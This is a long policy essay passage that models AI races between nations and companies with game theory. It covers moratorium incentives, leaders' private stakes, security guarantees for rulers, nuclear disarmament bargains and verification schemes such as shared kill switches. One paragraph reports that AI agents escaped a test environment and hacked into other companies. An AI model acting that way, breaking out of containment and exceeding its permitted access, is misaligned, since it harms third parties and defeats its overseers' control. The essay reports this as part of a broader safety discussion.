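RAND has a simpler version with two countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still has a chance x of coming first. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. Speeding up against a slower rival is worth it when

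(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Speeding up then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each speeds up whatever the other does and both end up 10 worse off than if neither had. If c is 30, neither wants to speed up first, but each will if it expects the other to. Both countries then do best if neither speeds up, so each needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

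Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar approach to ask when countries would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and a safe defeat a value of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the cost of losing control of the AI, and it can be much larger than 1. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to make its AI as safe as possible has none. The expected payoff of country i against country j is

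P(i wins) · [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ) · C] + P(i loses) · [sⱼ · (1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ) · C]

where s is 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for a country that pauses. The chance of winning depends on which country is more capable, which of them race, and how uncertain the technology is. One country still wins after a pause, so this moratorium is not a guaranteed share.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". The examples in the table come from putting numbers into their formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they illustrate.

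| World | What the countries do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal countries, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | Equal countries, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal countries, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The stronger pauses and the weaker races | Stronger country has a 90% chance if both choose the same policy, C from about 1 to 3.7 |

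Pausing gets easier if defeat is less terrible. With W at 0.7, two equal countries can both pause once C passes 0.8.

The RAND model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, because once one country speeds up, both suffer the full harm whoever wins. The other then has nothing to lose by speeding up too. In Roussel and colleagues' version, only the winner's safety matters, so a country that pauses might still win and prevent the disaster. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a dangerous AI could still do its damage after a safer one had won.

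The 15% is a rough figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Those surveys covered advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the danger a pause would remove.

### One reckless leader is enough

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as single rational actors. They point out that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, which may favor short-term decisions that conflict with the nation's long-term interest.

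A private prize is easy to add to their formulas. If W is 1 and a leader values a safe victory at 2 while a citizen values it at 1, all of that leader's thresholds double. If C is 2, two equal countries with faithful leaders could both pause. If one leader has the private prize, he will race even against a rival that pauses, because he would hold back only if C were above 3.2. The faithful leader will then race too. Citizens of both countries, including the faithful leader's, would have been better off with a pause.

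Polborn reaches a similar conclusion in a different model. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the loosest restrictions determine the risk for everyone. Being stricter than the most reckless player lowers a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer. If no player chooses at random, all players therefore have the same restrictions in every stable outcome, and how strict these can be depends only on the player who most wants to win.

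Suppose there are two players, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to how loose its restrictions are. A player that values victory a tenth as much as it fears catastrophe will keep loosening its restrictions until loosening them by another 1% would cut everyone's chance of survival by about 0.024%. For a leader who values victory as much as he fears catastrophe, that figure is about 0.17%, seven times as high. When even a small lead is likely to decide the contest, both players drop their restrictions altogether, however little they care about winning.

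### How much risk would citizens and leaders accept?

The following calculation, which is this reference's own, adds extinction to Forethought's example. Winning the race is worth 4, losing is worth 0 and an even split is worth about 3.7. Suppose one country has a 95% chance of winning, that racing carries a risk x of killing everyone, and that a deal carries none. If everyone values extinction at −D, and the leader gets a private prize b for dominance, the highest risk that makes racing worthwhile is

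x = (0.95 · (4 + b) − 3.7) / (0.95 · (4 + b) + D)

Citizens have a b of 0. In the table, the leader has a b of 1, so dominance is worth as much to him as a tenfold rise in wealth.

| Value of extinction | Most risk citizens accept | Most risk the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.7% | 7% |
| −100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| −1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If extinction is valued at −10, it is nearly four times as far below the deal as defeat is. The citizens and the leader then disagree about whether to race when the risk is between 0.7% and 7%, and the real risk could easily be in that range. If extinction is valued at −1,000, they disagree only when the risk is between 0.01% and 0.1%. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI system that precisely, and if the true risk were anywhere near 15%, neither would want to race.

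The fear of extinction brings the two limits much closer together, but the leader's limit is still about ten times the citizens'. Leaving extinction aside, racing is worth only 0.1 more than the deal to citizens and about 1.05 more to the leader. A worse catastrophe lowers both limits without changing those gains. The ratio also depends on the odds of winning. With a 99% chance of winning and extinction valued at −10, citizens would accept a 1.9% risk of extinction and the leader 8.4%. With a 90% chance, citizens wouldn't race even if it were perfectly safe, while the leader would still accept a 5.5% risk.

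Both limits are much higher if there is no deal. Suppose the rival will race anyway, with a 5% risk of killing everyone, and a country that stays out is sure to lose. If extinction is valued at −10, citizens would join the race as long as the total risk stayed below 31%, and the leader would join as long as it stayed below 36%. The leader's private prize makes little difference here because both he and the citizens badly want to avoid losing. If extinction is valued at −1,000, neither would join if the total risk exceeded about 5.5%.

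Companies face the same problem. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not the Bueno de Mesquita of selectorate theory), Wioletta Dziuda and Polborn, in which firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to be worse than no AI. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

### Would a ruler suffer the same fate?

A ruler might expect to survive a disaster that kills most of his people. Shelters would probably be useless against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, but they could help in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that AI had helped to start. In the example with extinction at −10, if the leader thinks he has an even chance of escaping, but no better off than after a defeat, the highest risk he will accept rises from 7% to 11%. If he is 90% sure of escaping, it rises to 18%. Abraham and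 colleagues mention that some countries may be able to push the risks of AI onto others, and a ruler with a shelter could similarly push them onto his own citizens.

A less deadly loss of control could have the opposite effect. Suppose AI took over the government but left people alive and comfortable. Citizens would lose their say in politics, which for many of them is already small, while the ruler would lose the power he had spent his life getting. An autocrat might therefore fear uncontrollable AI more than his subjects do, even if he worried less about their deaths.

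Rulers may also think that defeat is as bad as extinction. "Better dead than red" was a Cold War slogan, and a ruler who expects the victors to execute him has a more personal reason to hold that view. Suppose citizens value defeat at 0, as before, but the ruler values it at −10, the same as extinction. If the rival is certain to race and there is no deal, citizens will still be unwilling to race above a total risk of 31%. The ruler will race at any risk short of certain extinction, because staying out is as bad for him as extinction.

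If he can get a deal that he trusts, the same fear makes him more cautious. Even a 5% chance of defeat now frightens him, so the highest risk of extinction he will accept for a 95% chance of winning falls from 7% to about 4%. Citizens with the same fear wouldn't race at all if they trusted the deal, but they would accept a risk of up to 7% if they thought there was a 10% chance that the rival would cheat and win. Leaders who dread defeat therefore have the most at stake in whether an agreement is reliable.

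Even a ruler who fully expects to die in a catastrophe may accept more risk of one than an impartial person would. Bostrom's formula for when to launch superintelligence, which earlier gave different answers depending on a person's age, also gives different answers depending on how much danger the person already faces. Suppose safety work cuts the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe by about a tenth each year, and a successful launch would end all other dangers. An impartial person who cares only about humanity's survival, and thinks humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct from other causes, should wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. A ruler who cares only about himself, and has a 1% chance each year of dying in a war or a coup, would launch when the risk had fallen to 9%. If his chance of dying were 5% a year, he would launch at 33%.

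This can waste some of the benefit of safety research. Suppose the launch risk is 15% and a breakthrough cuts it to 8%. The ruler who was waiting for 9% would launch at once. Without the breakthrough he would have waited about five years, so humanity gains one percentage point of safety but loses five years in which to find out what else might go wrong. An impartial planner would have used the breakthrough to reach a 1% risk sooner.

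### Do leaders believe in the danger?

Fear of extinction won't restrain a leader who thinks the risk is negligible. In the example where extinction is valued at −10, a leader with no private prize who thinks the risk is a tenth of its real size will accept a real risk of about 7%. A well-informed leader with the private prize would accept the same risk, so citizens have as much reason to worry about one as the other.

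Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit the following month. They also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium and employs two of the co-authors, ran that poll. The evidence from governments is more mixed than this list suggests, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

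In 2026 the fear spread among people who stood to make a lot of money from AI. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its training. He added that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

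A week later, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked for much less than an immediate slowdown, and they gave up little by signing. Still, they wanted someone to be able to stop rapid progress, even though many of them own shares whose value depends on it.

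The heads of the companies went further in the autumn. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

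Few people would gain more than Altman or Amodei from winning, yet both asked the government to restrain them. This is some of the best evidence that shared danger can change the minds of people with large private payoffs. But the danger hasn't made them willing to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks careful companies can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His position is close to the example without a deal, in which fear of a rival's victory leads even people with no private prize to accept a lot of risk.

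David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a less flattering explanation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules they can afford and smaller ones can't. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita gives a reason to take both explanations seriously. He says firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company head could want both to stay alive and to have fewer competitors, and the same law might help with both.

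Actions that cost money are better evidence than essays. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule for its most advanced models and delayed an early stage of training its next one by six weeks. These delays are a real sacrifice in a close race, but a small one compared with the danger Amodei describes.

### The answer from Washington

President Trump rejected the September appeal within two days, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He also insisted that he wasn't downplaying the risk. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that his allies dismissed the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Sacks called the alarm a political ploy and suggested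 that someone had "orchestrated" the Anthropic researcher's resignation that set it off (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety more broadly, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). By early December the United States had passed no new law in response to the companies' appeal.

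A president with no private payoff might do the same for public-spirited reasons, if he thought the risk was tiny or was sure that China would race whatever he did. These motives are hard to tell apart from ambition, because people more readily doubt a danger when avoiding it would mean giving something up. A leader who wants dominance has a reason to believe the experts who call the risk small, and may believe them sincerely. The company heads had a similar reason to play down the danger but warned about it anyway, which makes them more credible, though Sacks would say that they had other reasons to exaggerate it.

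Congress may soon provide a better test. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and could pass a bill on AI, though the White House may not welcome it. A bill that put equal limits on every American company would still face Sacks's objection about small firms and Trump's about China. Congress could answer the first by exempting small models, and the second by applying the limits only if China accepted them too. If Trump still opposed the bill after both changes, neither objection would explain his opposition.

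## Can rulers be given enough security to hold back?

Money is a poor way to reassure a ruler who races because he expects a stronger rival to overthrow him. In Forethought's example, winning brings 10,000 units of resources and a deal brings 5,000. Suppose a ruler has an even chance of winning, would die if he lost, and values his survival as much as a hundred-thousandfold rise in wealth. He expects the other side to back his opponents after a deal, so he thinks he would have only a 10% chance of surviving and prefers to race. Giving his country all 10,000 units under the deal would only just change his mind. Raising his chance of survival under the deal from 10% to 16% would have about the same effect, and the other side would give up very little if it had no plans to overthrow him.

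The assurance a ruler needs depends on whom he fears. A promise not to invade is fairly easy to check, since armies are hard to hide. A promise not to fund his opponents, hack his police or spread propaganda is much harder to check, and a democratic government can't make it on behalf of its newspapers, its charities or the exiles living there.

A ruler may also want personal safety, such as exile or immunity from trial, whatever happens to his government. Nigeria offered Charles Taylor asylum when he gave up Liberia's presidency in 2003. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

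### Four nuclear bargains

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with the United States and Britain. In return, the two countries ended most sanctions and restored normal relations. Their officials indicated that they wanted him to change his policies, not to leave office, but neither country signed a treaty to protect him. The bargain held for seven years. In February 2011 Libyans rose against him, and in March, as his troops approached Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO bombed his army, and rebels caught and killed him in October.

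Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. But after three decades of trying, Libya was still far from having a bomb, so Gaddafi might not have had one to deter NATO with even if he had refused the bargain. He also fell to a revolt backed by foreign air power, which a promise not to invade wouldn't have covered. A dictator can still reasonably conclude that Western governments may make peace with him and then turn on him if his own people revolt.

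Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, and by mid-1996 Ukraine had sent the warheads to Russia. They made the promise to the country, whoever governed it, and none of them promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up weapons that it couldn't readily have used. Its leaders also weren't trying to save themselves from a coup or a revolt, so we can learn little from the case about frightened dictators. It does show the risk of relying on a promise from the likeliest attacker.

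North Korea has received several such promises. In 1994 the United States promised it formal assurances against nuclear attack, along with fuel oil and two reactors, in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In 2005 the United States said it had no intention of attacking or invading, and North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first bomb a year later. In June 2018 Trump promised Kim Jong Un security guarantees, but their talks broke down the following February.

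North Korea also demands an end to America's "hostile policy", a phrase that could cover sanctions, military exercises and even criticism of North Korean prisons. Each side accuses the other of cheating, so nobody can tell whether Kim would have disarmed for a promise he believed. In 2022 he declared his country's nuclear status irreversible.

### Iran in 2026

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran, European Countries Hold ‘Frank, Constructive’ Talks to Break Nuclear Stalemate* recounts that Trump left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and that Iran then broke the limits. The agreement mainly covered trade and nuclear work, not the regime's survival, but Trump's withdrawal showed Iran's rulers that a US president may not keep an agreement his predecessor made.

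Talks in 2025 collapsed when Israel attacked Iran that June (Michigan Public, 2026). *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks* (Brodersen, Gambrell and Lidman, 2026) reports that negotiators met again in Geneva on 26 February 2026, while the United States gathered warships and aircraft in the region. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, and the bombing killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day. In that time Trump also urged Iranians to overthrow their government once the bombs stopped falling (Fortune, 2026). *Trump says Iranian Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei killed in U.S.-Israeli strikes* (PBS News, 2026) quotes a post in which he called the death Iranians' greatest chance "to take back their Country".

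Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, sets out the terms of the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June to end their war. Each side promised not to start a war against the other and not to threaten or use force. Iran repeated its commitment never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it under inspection. The United States promised to end all sanctions, and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest. Trump soon threatened to attack again if the talks failed. Fighting resumed within about two weeks, after Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships. Israel's prime minister said the memorandum didn't bind his country.

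The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final agreement. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that the United States didn't need a deal and that he would bomb Iran again. Iran still has enriched uranium, and international inspectors have asked for urgent access to the tunnels where they believe Iran keeps some of it. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister said in early December that his country didn't trust the United States, but that he would still talk if Washington met seven Iranian demands or took steps to build confidence. Iran's chief negotiator, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, says that Tehran judges by actions and doesn't trust guarantees or words.

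Iran never traded a finished weapon for a promise of safety, so the war doesn't prove that disarming gets a ruler killed. A ruler could even draw the opposite lesson, that a programme close to success invites attack. But he would also see that negotiating didn't protect Khamenei. The regime survived Khamenei's death, and his son Mojtaba now holds his post, so a promise to spare a government may not be enough for the person who leads it.

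American voters may make such promises a little more reliable. Vice-President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in November's midterm elections, and the Arms Control Association thinks opposition in both parties makes escalation unlikely. That opposition may protect Iran's present leaders, though it came too late to protect Khamenei.

### The countries that didn't build a bomb

A broken security promise is more likely to make news than a country's quiet decision against nuclear weapons. The political scientists Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea dropped a secret weapons programme after the United States warned that it might withdraw its protection.

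The evidence on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more mixed. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper on preventing technology races, cites a study finding that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. It also cites evidence that countries which receive help with civilian nuclear technology are more likely to pursue weapons. Governments that never wanted a bomb find it easiest to sign, so the treaty may get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. Alliances, by contrast, can look less effective than they are, because the countries in most danger have the most reason to seek both a protector and a bomb.

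None of this carries over easily to the United States and China. South Korea relied on an ally to defend it from an enemy, whereas Beijing would be relying on its main rival not to attack, much as Ukraine relied on Russia.

### When the balance shifts

A promise between equals is easier to keep because each can punish the other for breaking it. But Forethought points out that sanctions and a bad reputation will no longer deter a side that later becomes dominant. The weaker side will then depend more on the promise and be less able to enforce it.

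Suppose a deal would give the ruler in the first example a 90% chance of survival if the other side kept its word, but he would lose both his life and his country's resources if it didn't. With an even chance of winning a race, he should sign only if he thinks the other side is at least 55% likely to keep its word. With a one-in-four chance of winning, 27% would be enough, but with a 90% chance he would have to be almost certain. At even odds, a citizen who cared only about resources would need 54% confidence. So although survival is easy to promise, a ruler who fears for his life still needs about as much trust as anyone else.

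The side that has pulled ahead faces the same choice as a country deciding whether to race. If failure would leave it with 1 unit, its citizens should again want a chance of success above 92% before breaking the deal, but a leader who values dominance as much as an extra tenfold rise in wealth would break it at 74%. Private payoffs therefore tempt leaders to race and also make their promises less believable.

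Once success in seizing dominance is certain, even faithful leaders have a material reason to cheat. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, countries might never reach that certainty, and China's missiles would protect its rulers better than any written guarantee.

### Technology in place of money

Stafford and Trager look for a pact that both sides would keep out of self-interest. In their model, a leader and a laggard compete to reach a breakthrough, and neither knows how far away it is. Every discovery along the way is useful, but research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts its research, they go back to racing.

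The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard would have caused.

Money works less reliably than shared technology. A laggard that received one large payment could take it and keep racing. If the leader paid in yearly instalments, its lead would grow while the laggard stood still. If the laggard could no longer catch up after three years, the leader would stop paying then, so the laggard would do better to restart its research in the third year. Expecting that, the leader would refuse to pay in the third year, and the laggard would restart in the second. The same reasoning rules out the first year, so neither would agree to the deal. Instalments can still work if discoveries come slowly enough. Shared technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough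 to race again. Shared technology also differs from the transfers that fail in Jackson and Morelli's model, which make the recipient more likely to win.

The pact works only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Both keep the pact only when the gap is two. Surprisingly, making defeat less harmful in this example makes the pact impossible at any gap, because the leader has less to lose from a race.

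The pact can hold without perfect inspections. For some parameter values in the model, the laggard complies even though the leader can't see its research, because secret work is expensive and an accident would expose it.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but other countries objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. American intelligence had judged that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added articles on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Swango, whom the paper cites, denies that the United States had committed itself to such a trade, though he accepts that other countries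 demanded something in return for signing.

The pact has a serious flaw for a ruler who fears overthrow, because it ensures that his rival reaches the breakthrough first. The model ends there, with the laggard suffering the harm of defeat in every later period and unable to respond. If that harm included prison or death, the ruler would need protection that lasted beyond the breakthrough, and old technology wouldn't provide it.

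### Reassuring Beijing about AI

China's nuclear weapons already make invasion very unlikely, so its rulers probably worry more about subversion. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the United States to reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to undermine the Communist Party's authority. They think this would give Chinese leaders room to take precautions. If the Party saw American AI as a tool for stirring up dissent, it might cut corners on safety, put its resources behind a single national company or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. In April 2025 they thought Beijing didn't yet see AI as a matter of the Party's survival, so reassurance might still come early enough to help.

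Brundage and Werner suggest that the two countries could check each other's commitments by tracking the use of computing power. Such tracking might reveal a huge training run, but not an intelligence agency spreading rumours on Chinese social media. Any reassurance would also have to hold after the president who gave it left office.

Other proposals would share the benefits of AI. Washington could offer money, new medicines or access to American models over the internet, but it could later withdraw most of them, so they would give a nervous ruler little security. He would feel safer with his own computing power and copies of the best models, which Washington would be much less willing to hand over.

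*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes sharing even those. The joint lab would train one model and adapt a version to each country's politics and values, and the two governments would split the computing power for running them roughly equally. Neither could then use a better model to dominate the other, and the Chinese Communist Party would have a version it could tolerate. Either government might still build something better in secret, so Goldstein and Salib would give the joint lab so much talent and computing power that no other lab could overtake it.

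The most detailed proposal is Plan A, set out in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how it could work without trust between the United States and China. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that both could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of the chips, and calculate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. More efficient training could shorten that time, which is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last for many decades.

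Plan A, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, also prepares for a breakdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that it would let the United States and China hold kill switches for each other's new data centres. Alternatively, each country could build them in a third country near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

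Kill switches are better than promises because they could restrain a country that had pulled ahead. But they might frighten the ruler they are supposed to reassure. If he used the new data centres to watch his own people, a foreign government could shut down that surveillance during an uprising. He might accept the switches more readily if they didn't cover the older, weaker systems that his police already use.

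Forethought suggests several other ways to enforce a deal. Two powers could grow at the same pace and punish small violations, as long as each could see what the other was doing and no single violation could be decisive. They could also sign shorter agreements, like the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, though each might then race to be stronger when the talks reopened. More ambitiously, each could install AI systems that would damage its own side if that side cheated, or the two could build an AI-controlled army to enforce the treaty.

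Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these could work. But an army strong enough to hold the United States or China to a treaty would also be strong enough to remove either government. To accept such an army, a ruler who won't trust his own generals with the best weapons would have to trust machines that his main rival had helped design.

### Whom would a guarantee protect?

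One objection to security guarantees is that if a dangerous AI programme earns a ruler protection, other rulers have a reason to start one. Stafford and Trager's model has this problem, because a country too far behind to pose a threat may get nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the problem by offering civilian technology to every country that gave up nuclear weapons, not only those close to having them. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers limited their help to countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. An AI agreement could offer countries with no advanced programme the same security as countries that have one.

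A slowdown may also help a rival catch up. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that China would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to close the gap. It also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike weapons that inspectors can count. Yet it describes the contest as one over inputs such as computing power and chip factories, and those can be counted. Alexander accepts that a tie would suit the country that is behind, and thinks this is why China might agree. The United States would have to decide whether lower risk was worth giving up some of its lead.

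Guarantees could also entrench dictators. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use it "to cement authoritarianism". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, similarly objects that Plan A overlooks how AI could concentrate power in the Party at home. He adds that the Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its security. If so, it might refuse to give up its own AI whatever Washington promised. But the Party can already buy cameras and facial recognition without a guarantee, so a guarantee would add to its security only by reducing the danger from abroad.

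Protecting a ruler might still harm citizens. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some human rights groups estimate that Iran's crackdown on nationwide protests killed more than 6,000 people. Countries that had promised not to interfere would have to stand aside in such a case. But foreign force doesn't reliably free people. Iran's regime survived the war, and Libya fell into years of civil conflict after Gaddafi's death.

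Suppose foreign pressure raises a regime's chance of falling from 2% a year to 3%. A guarantee that ended this pressure would lower the regime's chance of falling within 20 years from about 46% to 33%. If citizens valued a freer government as much as a tenfold rise in wealth, and valued extinction at −10 as in the earlier examples, they should accept the guarantee if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. They would need a larger reduction if AI was likely to make the regime permanent, because their grandchildren would live under it too.

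A narrow promise would require less sacrifice. Washington could promise not to attack China or use AI to stir up a revolt there, while remaining free to criticise the Party, take in refugees and impose sanctions for atrocities. It wouldn't have to help a ruler put down an uprising or sell him the means to do so. Beijing would want more, but it might find the narrow promise easier to believe, since an American president could keep it without silencing anyone.

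## Does a nation have an attitude to risk that its leader could betray?

Most of the examples so far gave every citizen the same logarithmic utility, so a leader who raced at middling odds was gambling against the wishes of the whole country. Real citizens differ in how much risk they would accept and in how likely they think a given bet is to pay off. If the nation has no single attitude to risk, it is harder to say whom a reckless leader has betrayed.

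### How much do people differ?

Economists often describe a person's caution by a number called relative risk aversion. It is 0 for a straight-line utility curve, 0.5 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and higher for curves that bend more sharply. Robert Barsky and his colleagues estimated it by asking people about imaginary gambles with their income. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, cite a median of about 7, with 5% of people at 1.3 or lower. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports that the people in Barsky's survey were aged 51 to 61 and that a tenth of them scored about 25 or more.

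By this measure, almost everyone is more risk-averse than someone with logarithmic utility. If the measure is taken literally, the median person would value a gamble with a 60% chance of 10,000 units and a 40% chance of 1 unit at only about 1.2 units. That is hard to believe, and answers about income may be a poor guide to a bet on a thousandfold change in wealth. The answers also don't measure how much people want their country to have power over others.

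If all citizens are cautious enough, it doesn't matter whose caution counts. Suppose a deal guarantees 5,000 units and the chance of winning the race is 60%. Someone with square-root utility values the race at about 3,650, and anyone more risk-averse values it at less. If every citizen is at least that cautious and they all agree on the odds, they all prefer the deal. Smith proves a general version of this for companies. If a firm never overrides its shareholders when they all agree, the value it places on a gamble must lie between the lowest and highest values that its shareholders would want it to use.

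Smith (a business professor, not the co-author of selectorate theory) also shows that a private stake can make the person in charge too careful. A shareholder with $600,000, of which $10,000 is in one large company, would want the company to tolerate sixty times as much risk as would an equally cautious manager who has everything invested in it. In an AI race, ordinary citizens are more like the manager, because their homes, jobs and families are usually in one country. A rich investor with property abroad can accept more risk to that country.

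### Adding up utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how a society could have an attitude to risk of its own. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain his result. Suppose that each citizen, and society as a whole, judges gambles by their expected utility, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever every citizen is. Then society's utility, U, must be a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

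U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, a₁ to aₙ, so the same citizens could form a cautious society or a bold one. It is also unclear what the utility numbers measure. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", that the numbers may have no connection to people's well-being. A man who would bet his house on a fair coin toss has a straight utility curve over that range, but losing the house might make him as miserable as it would make anyone else.

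The value a citizen places on a race depends heavily on the citizen's utility function. In this reference's own example, a deal guarantees each citizen 5,000 units, while a race has a 60% chance of giving each citizen 10,000 and a 40% chance of leaving each with 1. A citizen with logarithmic utility values the race at about 251 units, and one with linear utility values it at about 6,000.

If 55 people in a country of 100 are linear, a majority votes to race. Each of them gains about 1,000 units by their own reckoning, while each of the other 45 loses about 4,750, so the majority gains about 55,000 units in all and the minority loses about 214,000.

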